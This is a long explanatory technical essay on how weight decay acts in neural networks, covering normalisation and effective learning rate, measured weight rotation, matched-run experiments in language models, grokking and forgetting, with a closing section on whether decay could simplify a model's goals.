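Weights in language models stay far below the caps that weight decay sets, yet removing decay raises the loss. The main explanation involves normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network to a standard size. If a layer's output goes straight into normalisation, the length of the layer's weight vector has no effect on the network's predictions. Decay still changes that length, which determines how far each training step turns the vector.

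### Why the length stops mattering

Suppose a unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and produces 1, 2 and 6 for three examples. Batch normalisation subtracts the average, 3, and divides by the standard deviation, 2.16, which gives −0.93, −0.46 and 1.39. If we double the weights, the unit produces 2, 4 and 12, but the average and standard deviation also double, so the normalised values stay the same. The layer then multiplies these values by a learned number, called the gain, and adds a learned constant, so training can still change the size of the output. Layer normalisation works similarly but averages over the units in a layer for a single example, so the output stays the same only if the whole weight matrix is multiplied by one factor.

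The loss is therefore the same for w as for w times any positive number, so the data gradient is always at right angles to w. Doubling the weights halves the gradient and divides the curvature by four, because a step of a given size then changes the direction of w half as much.

The curvature is zero along the length of the vector, so by the formula h/(h + λ), decay should shrink the vector all the way to zero. But this shrinking doesn't change any prediction. Van Laarhoven (2017) pointed out in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* that a normalised layer can compute the same function with much smaller weights, and so with a much smaller L2 penalty. The penalty therefore doesn't favour simple functions over complicated ones.

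In the other directions, the curvature depends on the length of the weights. A direction with h = 0.05 at length 2 has h = 0.2 at length 1, although the network computes the same function. With λ = 0.1, the data support that direction weakly at length 2 and fairly well at length 1. Comparing h with λ therefore reveals little about a normalised layer unless one also knows how long its weights are.

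### The length sets the speed of learning

A step of size 0.1 at right angles to a vector of length 1 turns the vector by about 0.1 radians. The same step turns a vector of length 2 by only 0.05 radians. The gradient is also half as large at length 2, so under plain gradient descent the step is half as long and the turn is 0.025 radians. The turn under gradient descent is proportional to η/‖w‖², where η is the learning rate and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Adam divides out the gradient's size, so its turn is proportional to η/‖w‖. These ratios are called the effective learning rate. Weight decay raises the effective learning rate by keeping the weights short.

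Van Laarhoven tested this on CIFAR-10, using an image classifier with four convolutional layers and batch normalisation. His theory predicts that the best η is inversely proportional to λ for gradient descent, and to the square root of λ for Adam with an L2 penalty. The measured values closely followed both predictions. When he reset the weights to length 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect on the test error except at very large values.

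Zhang and colleagues tracked the effective learning rate while training a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, with batch normalisation in every layer except the last. Without decay, the weights grew and the effective learning rate fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. With decay, it stayed roughly constant between the scheduled cuts in η. Applying decay only to the last layer, the only layer where it could constrain the function directly, made no visible difference to test accuracy. Applying it to the normalised layers gave most of the benefit.

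They then trained a network without decay. After every pass, they rescaled each layer's weights to the length they had in the network with decay. This closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. Bjorck and colleagues later used the same kind of test to study early and late decay.

Van Laarhoven concluded that an L2 penalty has no regularising effect in normalised networks, and it's true that the penalty doesn't limit which functions the network can compute. But decay raised the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' ResNet from 73.6% to 77.7%. They attribute the gain to gradient noise, which earlier work had linked to better results on new examples. Decay strengthens the effect of this noise by making each step turn the weights further, so on their account it regularises indirectly.

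### How far the weights turn at each step

A step at right angles to the weights always makes them longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, while decay makes them shorter. Together, one step changes the squared length to

(1 − ηλ)² × length² + step².

When ηλ is small, (1 − ηλ)² is very nearly 1 − 2ηλ. The length therefore stops changing when step² = 2ηλ × length². For small steps, the turn is the step divided by the length, so at this balance

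turn per step ≈ √(2ηλ).

With η = 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, the weights turn by 0.0077 radians per step, a little under half a degree. The gradient doesn't appear in the formula. If a layer's gradients double under plain gradient descent, its weights grow until they are √2 times as long, and the turn per step returns to its old value.

Under AdamW without momentum, each weight moves by about η per step. The table shows what happens to a layer with starting weights of typical size 0.02, if η stays at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and every step is at right angles to the weights:

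| Steps | Typical weight, no decay | Turn per step, no decay | Typical weight, λ = 0.1 | Turn per step, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.0150 | 0.020 | 0.0150 |
| 10,000 | 0.036 | 0.0083 | 0.030 | 0.0100 |
| 100,000 | 0.097 | 0.0031 | 0.039 | 0.0078 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.301 | 0.0010 | 0.039 | 0.0077 |

Decay stops the weights from growing but doesn't make them smaller than they were at the start. As a result, after a million steps the layer turns about eight times faster than it would without decay.

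The typical weight settles at √(η/(2λ)), which is 0.039 here. This is about 1/260 of AdamW's cap of 1/λ = 10, because unrelated steps partly cancel.

The balance also determines how quickly a layer loses its old direction. If each step turns the vector by √(2ηλ) in a random way, the cosine of the angle between the current direction and the direction t steps earlier is about e^(−ηλt). After 1/(ηλ) steps, or 33,000 in this example, the cosine is 0.37. Wang and Aitchison derived the same timescale by treating the weights as a moving average of updates.

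### Measured rotation

*Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) extended the balance to several optimisers and compared it with real training. For AdamW with its usual momentum of 0.9, the paper's formula predicts that the weights turn by 0.0018 per step, compared with 0.0077 without momentum. Momentum averages the gradients, which shortens each step, but successive steps point in similar directions and add up, so the weights settle at the same length as without momentum.

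They derived these formulas for pure noise, in which the gradients contain no useful signal, but the predictions also held in real networks. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, and in a version of the language model GPT-2 that also normalised its weights, all the layers that were insensitive to length settled at the predicted rotation. An ordinary GPT-2 often came close too.

The rotation depends only on the product ηλ, but doubling η and halving λ can still change the result. Practitioners usually don't apply decay to gains and biases, so the learning rate alone controls how fast those change. When Kosson and colleagues varied η and λ with their product fixed, the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet changed considerably. The gains and biases barely changed at very small learning rates and changed too fast at very large ones. So λ also sets how fast the weights learn relative to the other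 parameters.

In the table, the layer turns about twice as fast at the start as at the balance. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this is one reason training usually begins with a warm-up, a short phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Without warm-up, their GPT-2 learned faster at first but ended with a higher loss. When they kept the length of each weight vector fixed and set the rotation directly, skipping the warm-up made little difference.

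The balance moves when the learning rate changes. Cutting η to a tenth cuts the turn per step at balance to about a third, but the weights need many steps to reach their new length because decay also slows as η falls. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* describes the same balance using the ratio of gradient size to weight size, which settles at √(2λ/η) under gradient descent. In a 50-layer ResNet, the ratio in every normalised layer moved toward this value, then fell behind it as η approached zero. In a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens, the overall gradient size more than doubled near the end. Runs of 10 billion tokens were too short to show this rise. Scaling the decay down with the learning rate removed most of the rise and lowered the loss.

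### The same speed in every layer

Under AdamW, the balanced rotation is the same in every normalised layer, whatever the size of its gradients. Under Adam with an L2 penalty, it depends on the gradient size, so some layers turn much faster than others. In an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, Kosson and colleagues found that rotation varied 30-fold between layers with the best L2 settings. Producing that difference under AdamW would take a roughly thousandfold range of learning rates. AdamW's accuracy was about half a percentage point higher, and forcing all layers to turn at the same speed under the L2 version roughly closed the gap.

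This gives another reason for AdamW's advantage. Bjorck and colleagues proposed that AdamW does better because it doesn't mix the penalty with the data gradient. The two explanations are compatible, since that mixing makes the pull toward zero depend on gradient size.

Kosson and colleagues also trained networks without decay, using an optimiser that holds each weight vector at a fixed length and turns it by the angle that the formula predicts. The table compares test results for three versions of training with the same settings:

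| Task | AdamW with decay | AdamW without decay | Fixed length, set rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer ResNet (accuracy) | 92.2% | 91.1% | 92.4% |
| ImageNet, small vision transformer (accuracy) | 72.1% | 69.3% | 71.3% |
| German-to-English translation (BLEU score, higher is better) | 34.6 | 34.6 | 20.0 |
| Wikitext, GPT-2 (perplexity, lower is better) | 19.6 | unstable | 19.0 |
| OpenWebText, GPT-2 (loss, lower is better) | 3.18 | 3.21 | 3.18 |

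Controlling the rotation recovered the benefit of decay on four of the five tasks, although the vision transformer needed light tuning to catch up fully. On the translation task, decay was too weak to affect the original run, which never reached the balance. The formula therefore gave a much slower rotation than the run had used. After some tuning, the score rose to 34.7.

### When the optimiser uses curvature

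Zhang and colleagues identified three mechanisms by which weight decay acts in 2018. One works through the effective learning rate, and the other two concern K-FAC, an optimiser that divides the gradient by an estimate of the curvature.

In a linear network trained with one version of K-FAC, decay is equivalent to penalising the sensitivity of the outputs to changes in the inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that decay also greatly reduced this sensitivity in nonlinear classifiers. Less sensitive networks tend to do better on new examples, so this effect is closer to traditional regularisation than a change in learning speed is.

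The remaining mechanism involves a constant that K-FAC adds to its curvature estimate for stability. As the weights grow, the curvature falls and the constant starts to dominate the estimate, so K-FAC becomes close to plain gradient descent. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so the curvature estimate stays useful.

In a 32-layer ResNet without batch normalisation, weight decay raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.5% to 86.6% with gradient descent and from 85.2% to 90.6% with K-FAC. The effective learning rate therefore does not fully explain the effect of decay for every optimiser, though almost all large language models use first-order methods such as AdamW and Muon.

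### Language models are only partly normalised

In most language models, each layer reads a normalised copy of a running total, then adds its output to that total without normalising the output first. Doubling the weights that produce the output doubles that layer's contribution relative to all the others, so the predictions change.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list further exceptions in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. Doubling both the value and output matrices in an attention layer multiplies the layer's contribution by four. Doubling the weights of the final layer makes the model more confident in its predictions. But in models that also normalise queries and keys, the length of the query and key matrices has no effect.

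The data therefore do constrain the length of many weight matrices in a language model. The argument that assumes exact insensitivity to length doesn't apply there, and experiments have to settle whether decay still acts mainly through the effective learning rate.

### Copying the effective learning rate without decay

In their language-model experiments, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on about 3.3 billion tokens of web text. Runs with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 had a higher loss than a run without decay early in training, but a lower loss at the end. Gradient descent with momentum also gained from decay, and an L2 penalty in Adam worked as well as decoupled decay. The gain therefore doesn't depend on using an adaptive optimiser, or on whether the pull is added to the gradient or applied directly to the weights.

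They explain the pattern with a standard bound for linear least squares. After t steps, the remaining error is at most about

(1 − ημ)^t × (starting distance)² + ησ²,

where μ is the smallest curvature and σ² measures the gradient noise. A larger η shrinks the starting error faster but leaves more noise. With decay, the effective learning rate stays higher, so noise keeps the loss up at first. When the schedule lowers the learning rate, the noise fades and the faster progress becomes visible.

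To test this, D'Angelo and colleagues trained a model without decay and chose its learning rate at every step so that η/‖w‖ matched that of a run with decay. The two runs then had closely matching losses throughout training. An unusual learning rate schedule can therefore replace decay, at least in its effect on this loss.

The match held only with 32-bit numbers. Most large-scale training uses bfloat16, a faster 16-bit format that keeps only 7 bits for the digits of each number. In that format, the matched runs diverged partway through. Ordinary runs without decay also diverged late in training, from all three random starts, when the learning rate was 0.001 and the model read 1,024 tokens at a time. Decay prevented this, as did a learning rate of 0.0006, but the lower rate made training slower. Decay therefore has a practical benefit that a matched learning rate doesn't provide, although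 D'Angelo and colleagues don't establish exactly how larger weights cause the failure.

### Twenty-six matched comparisons

In August 2026, Liu and colleagues tested the idea much more widely. In each comparison, they recorded η/‖W‖ for every weight matrix in a reference run, where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared weights. They then trained the same model with a very different learning rate, which rose steadily, fell steadily or oscillated. After each step, they rescaled the matrices so that η/‖W‖ matched the reference run. If this ratio determines how the loss develops, the loss curves should coincide.

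The losses nearly matched. Across 26 comparisons, the median of the average difference in loss was 0.0025, and every comparison stayed below 0.005. The models had between 124 million and about a billion weights and included mixture-of-experts models and a model with a form of attention that needs less computation. They were trained on three text datasets with three optimisers: AdamW, Muon and Signum, which uses only the sign of an averaged gradient.

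For comparison, changing only the random starting weights of a 124-million-weight model shifted the loss by 0.011 on average, and changing only the order of the training data shifted it by 0.016. Liu and colleagues measured this variation in a single configuration. The matched runs shared their starting weights and data order, which by itself makes their losses more alike. The comparison shows that the differences between matched runs are too small to matter in practice, but it doesn't show that these runs were as different as two independent ones.

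Decay was off in all 26 comparisons because the experimenters set the length of the weights directly. In a separate test of decay, Liu and colleagues recorded η/‖W‖ in an AdamW run with λ = 0.1, then trained the same model without decay, changing only its learning rate to reproduce the recorded ratio. The average difference in loss between the two runs was 0.0048. The losses also matched when a run with decay reproduced the ratio from a run without it.

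A single decay constant has the same effect as a learning rate that rises to compensate for growing weights. The run without decay needed a learning rate that climbed through most of training to about 0.04, while the standard schedule for that model peaks at 0.0018.

The remaining difference of 0.0048 is about a sixth of the 0.03 increase in loss that Kosson and colleagues found when they removed decay from GPT-2 runs on the same kind of text. The effective learning rate appears to account for most of the benefit of decay, but the experiment does not rule out a direct effect of perhaps a sixth of the total.

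### Where the match weakens

The table shows the average difference in loss between matched runs of a 124-million-weight model under various conditions:

| Condition | Average difference in loss |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.0023 |
| No normalisation of queries and keys | 0.0052 |
| No normalisation of queries and keys, and fixed gains | 0.0184 |
| Learning rate and weight length oscillate together 2 times | 0.0028 |
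| Learning rate and weight length oscillate together 32 times | 0.0075 |

Without normalised queries and keys, the match is about half as precise, which is unsurprising because the length of the query and key matrices then affects the predictions. Fixing the gains raises the difference to 0.018, more than a change of random seed produces. This is more surprising, because fixing them makes the network less sensitive to the length of its weights and so should improve the match.

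A possible reason is that learnable gains can adjust when the weights feeding one part of the network become longer, restoring the balance between that part and the others. Fixed gains can't do this. The oscillation experiments fit this account, since the gains take time to adjust and may not keep up with fast changes. Liu and colleagues also suspect some form of compensation with a limited speed, but they regard the mechanism as an open question.

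Query and key normalisation and learned gains are common but not universal in language models, so how close the match is depends on the design. Vision transformers followed the same pattern, with average differences of 0.0032 in the standard model and 0.0065 after both changes.

### Why the benefit comes late

Liu and colleagues also explain why a run with decay often looks worse than one without it until near the end. As in D'Angelo and colleagues' account, a higher effective learning rate speeds up learning but adds noise, which hides the progress until the learning rate falls.

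This account implies that the benefit of decay should depend on how long the learning rate falls at the end of training. In a model with 135 million weights, Liu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after warm-up and lowered it only in a final phase. When that phase took up 10% of training, the run with λ = 0.1 still had a higher loss at the end than the run without decay. When it took up 30%, the loss with decay fell below the loss without it. A comparison that stops too early, or lowers the learning rate too briefly, can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about decay.

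Smaller weights do not always give a lower loss. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues let the weights follow roughly the same path as a run with λ = 0.3 early in training, then made them grow faster near the end. The larger weights lowered the effective learning rate more sharply, and the final loss was lower than with ordinary decay. Scaled weight decay acts in a similar way, because its pull weakens as the learning rate falls.

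The effective learning rate also helps to predict the loss curves of new runs. Liu and colleagues used four runs, with and without decay, to fit a formula that computes the whole loss curve from a learning rate schedule. They then applied it to two runs that used Adam with Hyperball, a method that holds each weight matrix at a constant length. The typical error was 0.25 with the ordinary learning rate as input and 0.021 with the effective learning rate.

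### Two meanings of stability

Practitioners often credit weight decay with making training stable. The bfloat16 result supports this if "stable" means that the loss doesn't blow up. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (May 2026) instead examines how sharply the loss curves in its steepest direction. Weight decay slowed the growth of this curvature, which levelled off near 80 in a classifier without convolutions, below the usual limit of about 100.

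That classifier had one hidden layer of 200 units, and the experiment covered 20 values of λ. Below a critical value of λ, the curvature still settled at the usual limit. Above it, the curvature settled at lower levels as λ increased, and the test loss did not get worse. Results at λ = 0.02 were consistent across six random starts.

Above the critical value, according to the study, shrinking the weights lowers the curvature faster than steps along the data gradient raise it. The loss still rose on some steps, as it does at the usual limit, so the lower curvature didn't mean that training had moved away from the edge of instability.

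In a fully normalised network, shrinking the weights raises the curvature, so the condition for this effect can't hold there. However, earlier work cited in the study shows that decay lowers the curvature of such networks after correcting for the length of the weights. The study's own experiments all used plain gradient descent on the full set of 5,000 images, which it lists as a limitation. They are therefore weak evidence about language models, which train with noisy gradients and adaptive optimisers.

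### Does decay act as a regulariser in language models?

D'Angelo and colleagues write in their abstract that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", meaning it doesn't help by restricting the model to small weights. They soften "never" to "seldom" in their conclusion.

For language models, the evidence on new text comes from comparing training and validation loss in models with 124 million and 774 million weights. The gap between the two losses stayed close to zero throughout training, with or without decay, and the validation loss depended on the training loss but not on λ. This is expected when a model sees nearly every batch for the first time, because there is almost no overfitting for a regulariser to reduce. The result supports the claim for training that passes over the data about once, but it doesn't justify the word "never".

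A model can overfit when its training data repeat. In the 2025 experiments on diffusion language models, a standard model that saw the same billion tokens 96 times did much worse on new text without weight decay than with it. Keeping the weights small may not be what helped, because decay also raised the effective learning rate. For image classifiers, which also see their data many times, Zhang and colleagues found that copying the effective learning rate recovered nearly all of the gain in test accuracy. That result may not carry over to language models, which don't have normalisation after almost every layer as those classifiers did.

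A more decisive experiment would be to train a language model on repeated text without decay, match its effective learning rate to that of a run with decay, and compare the two on new text. Liu and colleagues matched the rates precisely but measured the training loss. D'Angelo and colleagues also checked the validation loss, but their model saw its training data only about once.

Average loss can also hide differences between models. Liu and colleagues limit their claim to loss and caution that two models with the same loss curve may differ in their weights, internal representations and performance on later tasks. Decay affects some of these. In Han and colleagues' experiments, choosing λ by pretraining loss would have ruled out the setting that did best on reasoning tasks after further training.

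## Does weight decay remove structure that the training data no longer use?

A network can often fit its training data in more than one way. Suppose it learns one solution, then another that fits the same data with smaller weights. The gradient from the data should then stop counteracting decay on the old solution's weights, so they should shrink until mainly the new solution is left. Several small networks behave this way, but the removal takes many steps, and decay can remove a useful solution the same way.

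### Two ways to produce the same output

Suppose a model has to output 3 on its only training example, and its output is p₁ + 3p₂. The old solution is p₁ = 3 and p₂ = 0, but p₁ = 0 and p₂ = 1 gives the same output with much smaller parameter values.

If p₁ and p₂ are single weights that start at the old solution, decay moves them toward the pair with the smallest norm that fits the data, as in the earlier example with two weights and one training example. p₁ shrinks and p₂ grows while the output stays close to 3. With a small λ, the weights end near 0.3 and 0.9, so the old solution still supplies a tenth of the output. If p₁ and p₂ are instead products of two weights, and p₂ doesn't start at exactly zero, decay acts like an L1 penalty on the products and p₁ goes to zero.

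The training loss hardly changes during the switch, but the predictions on new inputs can change a lot.

### Memorising first, generalising later

Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that when they trained small networks on tasks such as modular arithmetic, accuracy on unseen examples often jumped long after training accuracy had reached 100%. They called this delayed generalisation grokking.

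In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. Their one-layer transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 113, like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Each step used all the training pairs, so an epoch (one pass through the data) was a single step. The network soon got every training pair right, but it took about 10,000 epochs to get the other pairs right.

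The final network turns each number into an angle, adds the angles and reads off the answer, using waves of five particular frequencies. Memorised answers have no reason to be confined to those five waves, so Nanda and colleagues could track the two solutions separately:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It is low if the general method works.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies. It is low if memorisation works without the general method.

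| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during clean-up. Nanda and colleagues conclude that decay probably drives both phases, and that the sudden improvement comes from removing memorised answers after the general method is in place. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports a similar sequence for other group operations, which generalise addition.

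The speed of decay is consistent with this reading. With ηλ = 0.001, an idle weight halves every 693 epochs, so the 4,600 epochs of clean-up would leave about 1% of its value. Circuit formation lasted longer, and a weight that was idle throughout it would have kept only 0.03%. The memorised solution was still there when clean-up began, so the training data must have been partly supporting it until then.

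Clean-up was also incomplete. When Nanda and colleagues stripped the finished network's output of every wave that the general method doesn't use, the loss fell by 70%. The loss was already tiny, so the leftover waves did little harm.

### Why decay favours the general method

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) defines a circuit as a part of a network that computes answers in a particular way. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits, the scores from which the network computes its probabilities, with small weights. A memorising circuit has more to store with each additional training example, so it needs larger weights to reach the same logits, while a general method needs the same weights for any number of examples. Above some critical number of examples, the general method is therefore more efficient.

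Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. As the number of examples grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce a given logit, while networks that used the general method did not.

The theory also predicts that grokking can reverse. Varma and colleagues trained a network on all pairs of numbers until it answered every pair correctly, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell almost to zero, which they call ungrokking. The general method still gave the right answer for every remaining example, but memorising those few examples required a smaller weight norm.

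The final accuracy was nearly the same for every λ tested. The theory predicts this because λ scales the weight-decay penalty on both circuits by the same factor. A larger λ can speed up the replacement without changing which circuit the model ends up using.

### How the strength of decay sets the delay

If decay has to remove the old solution, the delay should be proportional to 1/(ηλ), as *Omnigrok* (2022) predicted. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) provides a good test. Its networks had about 303,000 weights and learned to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time, using AdamW with η = 0.001. The table gives the number of steps, averaged over three runs, until accuracy on unseen additions reached 90%. The last column is this number multiplied by ηλ.

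| λ | Steps to generalise | Steps × ηλ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |
| 0 | never | – |

The last column is nearly constant from λ = 0.1 to 0.5, so a single 1/λ rule fits those runs well, although Xu describes a fast and a slow regime with a boundary near λ = 0.3. Only λ = 1 departs from this rule, perhaps because the network needs some minimum time to build the general method however fast decay acts.

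Other networks follow the rule less closely. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), a network without attention generalised after 10,100 steps at ηλ = 10⁻⁴ and after 2,300 steps at 10⁻³, so a tenfold increase in decay shortened the delay only 4.4-fold. When ηλ was 3 × 10⁻³ or more, the weights shrank almost to zero and accuracy stayed at 1%, the level of guessing.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives the grokking delay exactly for models that are linear in their weights. As in Krogh and Hertz's linear networks, only decay acts in directions that don't affect any training prediction. Some of these directions affect predictions on new inputs, so the error on new inputs falls only as fast as decay shrinks the weights in those directions. If the decay term is included in the momentum, with coefficient β, the delay is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ).

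Kim tested the formula on a network that learned addition modulo 17. Across the settings that generalised in time, the delay was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/(ηλ), with an exponent of 1.01. However, all runs shared one starting point and one split of the data. Kim also identified the free directions early in training and tracked the weights along them. These weights shrank several times more slowly than the error on new inputs fell. The network was still changing how it represented its inputs, so its improvement didn't come only from idle weights shrinking.

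### Grokking without weight decay

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks never generalised without decay, as did Xu. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same for small networks trained with Adam, where none of five runs without decay generalised within 15,000 epochs. But in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), networks with 12,000 weights trained on addition modulo 10 generalised in 20% of runs without decay, 90% of runs at λ = 0.1 and none at λ = 1.

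*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of grokking that doesn't depend on weight decay. Early in training, a network can behave like a linear model with fixed features, which is called lazy training. It first fits the data with those features and only later learns better ones. In the theory of *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025), weight decay may trigger or speed up this transition.

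*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) explains why so many networks nevertheless seem to need decay. Once a classifier gets every training example right, it can keep lowering its loss by making all its logits larger. The loss adds up exponentials of the logits, which computers store with limited precision. In 32-bit numbers, once the right answer's logit leads the others by about 17, the other terms are too small to change the sum. The computed loss is then exactly zero, the gradient for the right answer vanishes, and learning stops.

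To test this, Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Their networks then generalised without any regularisation on three standard tasks, while the weights grew substantially. They also built an optimiser that drops the part of the gradient pointing along the weights, which mostly scales up the logits. One network trained this way reached 100% accuracy on unseen examples within 400 steps, without first going through a memorisation phase. They conclude that weight decay mainly prevents numerical errors and runaway logits.

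These results show that a network can generalise without weight decay and without shrinking its weights, which is strong evidence that clean-up is not the only route to generalisation. They don't contradict Nanda and colleagues' measurement that memorisation faded when decay was on, because the fading could have happened without being necessary for generalisation.

Weight decay may also help a network keep a general solution. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network trained without decay that generalised but later lost this ability as its weights kept growing. An otherwise identical run with λ = 0.01 kept its accuracy.

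### How long an idle weight lasts

Grokking experiments use far stronger decay than language models do. The earlier formula e^(−ηλt) gives the share of an idle weight that survives:

| Setting | ηλ | Steps | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tuning run | 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 99.99% |
| Longer fine-tuning run with stronger decay | 10⁻⁶ | 10,000 | 99% |
| Clean-up in Nanda and colleagues' network | 10⁻³ | 4,600 | 1% |
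| Pretraining | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ on average | 500,000 | 0.055% |

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a narrower task, is therefore too short for decay to remove unused structure. The short run shrinks an idle weight by 0.01%, so a signal that passes through three idle matrices weakens by 0.03%. Consistent with this, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that changing λ had only a small and noisy effect on the loss.

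Pretraining is long enough for weight decay to remove unused structure, but only if that structure falls out of use early. If the learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, a weight that becomes idle when a tenth of the steps remain still has about 86% of its size at the end of training.

### Does further training erase unused abilities?

Weight decay sets only a lower limit on how much a model forgets, because later updates can also overwrite what it has learned. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured forgetting directly by adding benchmark questions to the training data of language models. They trained a model with 124 million weights and inserted the questions during one stretch of 2.5 billion tokens. After another 12.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, the model did no better on those questions than on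 questions it had never seen, even if it had seen the inserted ones 144 times.

They also inserted questions four times into the training of OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, which raised its accuracy on them by 17 percentage points on average. After 25,000 more steps of ordinary training, 87% of this gain was gone. At the illustrative ηλ of 3 × 10⁻⁵ used earlier, decay alone would shrink an idle weight to 47% of its original size over that many steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable because accuracy isn't proportional to weight size, but Bordt and colleagues also found that measured forgetting was faster than the total decay implied. They estimate that many large models, including Llama 3 405B, have forgotten the data they saw at the start of training.

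An ability can behave differently from memorised questions, which are a narrow kind of knowledge. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, the ability to work out an answer from examples in the input, in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. Each input contained eight labelled images and a ninth for the network to label. The labels never changed during training, so the network could either copy the label of a matching image in the input or recall the label from its weights.

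The networks first learned to copy. When trained much longer without decay, they gradually stopped copying and relied on memory, while the training loss kept falling. With an L2 penalty, they seemed to keep the ability to copy, and memory faded instead. Singh and colleagues suggest that the circuits for copying and memory compete. Varma and colleagues add that copying is a general method, so decay should favour it when there is enough data. In this case, decay protected an ability that training would otherwise have replaced.

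In the simplified model of *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), in-context learning fades only if there is some L2 penalty. But the penalty applied only to the attention head, which does the copying, so it penalized only one of the two competing mechanisms. *Learning to Forget* (2026) argues that a single decay rate for all weights can't separate lasting knowledge from outdated knowledge, and proposes learning a separate rate for each weight.

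### Structure that the data still use

Decay can also change structure without removing it. Xu (2026), in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, trained a small transformer to track how deeply nested each position is in a sequence of brackets. After the network had generalised, Xu continued its training with four values of λ:

| λ after generalising | Accuracy on new sequences | Depth readable by a linear formula (R²) | Length of the weight vector |
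|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.3% | 0.99 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 97.2% | 0.90 | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 98.2% | 0.85 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 98.5% | 0.71 | 14.3 |

The network kept its method even without decay. Stronger decay made the depth harder to read from the network's internal values with a linear formula, but a small nonlinear network could still read it almost perfectly in every case, so decay had only changed how the network stored the depth.

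Xu also found two directions in the attention weights along which small changes hardly affected the output, but deleting both directions cut accuracy by 58 percentage points. A direction can therefore be very flat near the current weights and still be essential, so low curvature alone doesn't show that the direction is no longer needed to fit the data.

### Would decay simplify a model's goals?

Some people who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have extended the clean-up argument to goals. They argue that decay should push a model toward the simplest of the options with the same training loss, so a goal should wear away or turn into a simpler one unless it gives a lower loss than the simpler one. This would apply to good goals as well as bad ones, so a model with exactly the intended goal might drift toward a rough approximation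 that does equally well in training.

The evidence that weight decay can remove an unused goal is indirect, since the experiments above concern arithmetic, brackets and memorised questions. During typical fine-tuning, decay removes only about 0.01% of an idle weight, which is too little to have a noticeable effect. Fine-tuning can still change a model's goals through the data gradient. With AdamW, λ = 0.01 and a weight of 0.01, a full-sized update from the data is 10,000 times larger than the decay. Decay could more plausibly remove a goal during pretraining, if the goal forms early and then has no effect on the loss for hundreds of thousands of steps.

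For weight decay to remove a goal, the goal would also have to be separable from everything else the network does. Xu's multi-task networks spread their solutions across all their weights. Changing every weight by 5% destroyed their performance, and so did deleting the smallest weights. If a goal relies on the same weights as useful abilities, training will keep most of those weights in place. But decay can still act on any combination of changes to the shared weights that alters the goal without altering the training loss, as it does on the difference between the two thermometer weights.

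Decay favours the goal that needs smaller weights, which may not be the one that is simpler to describe. The two differed in Abudy and colleagues' networks. In Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiment, memorising the answers to a small training set took smaller weights than learning the rule for addition, although the rule is much easier to state. On narrow training data, decay might therefore replace a simple general goal with a collection of habits that fit only those data.
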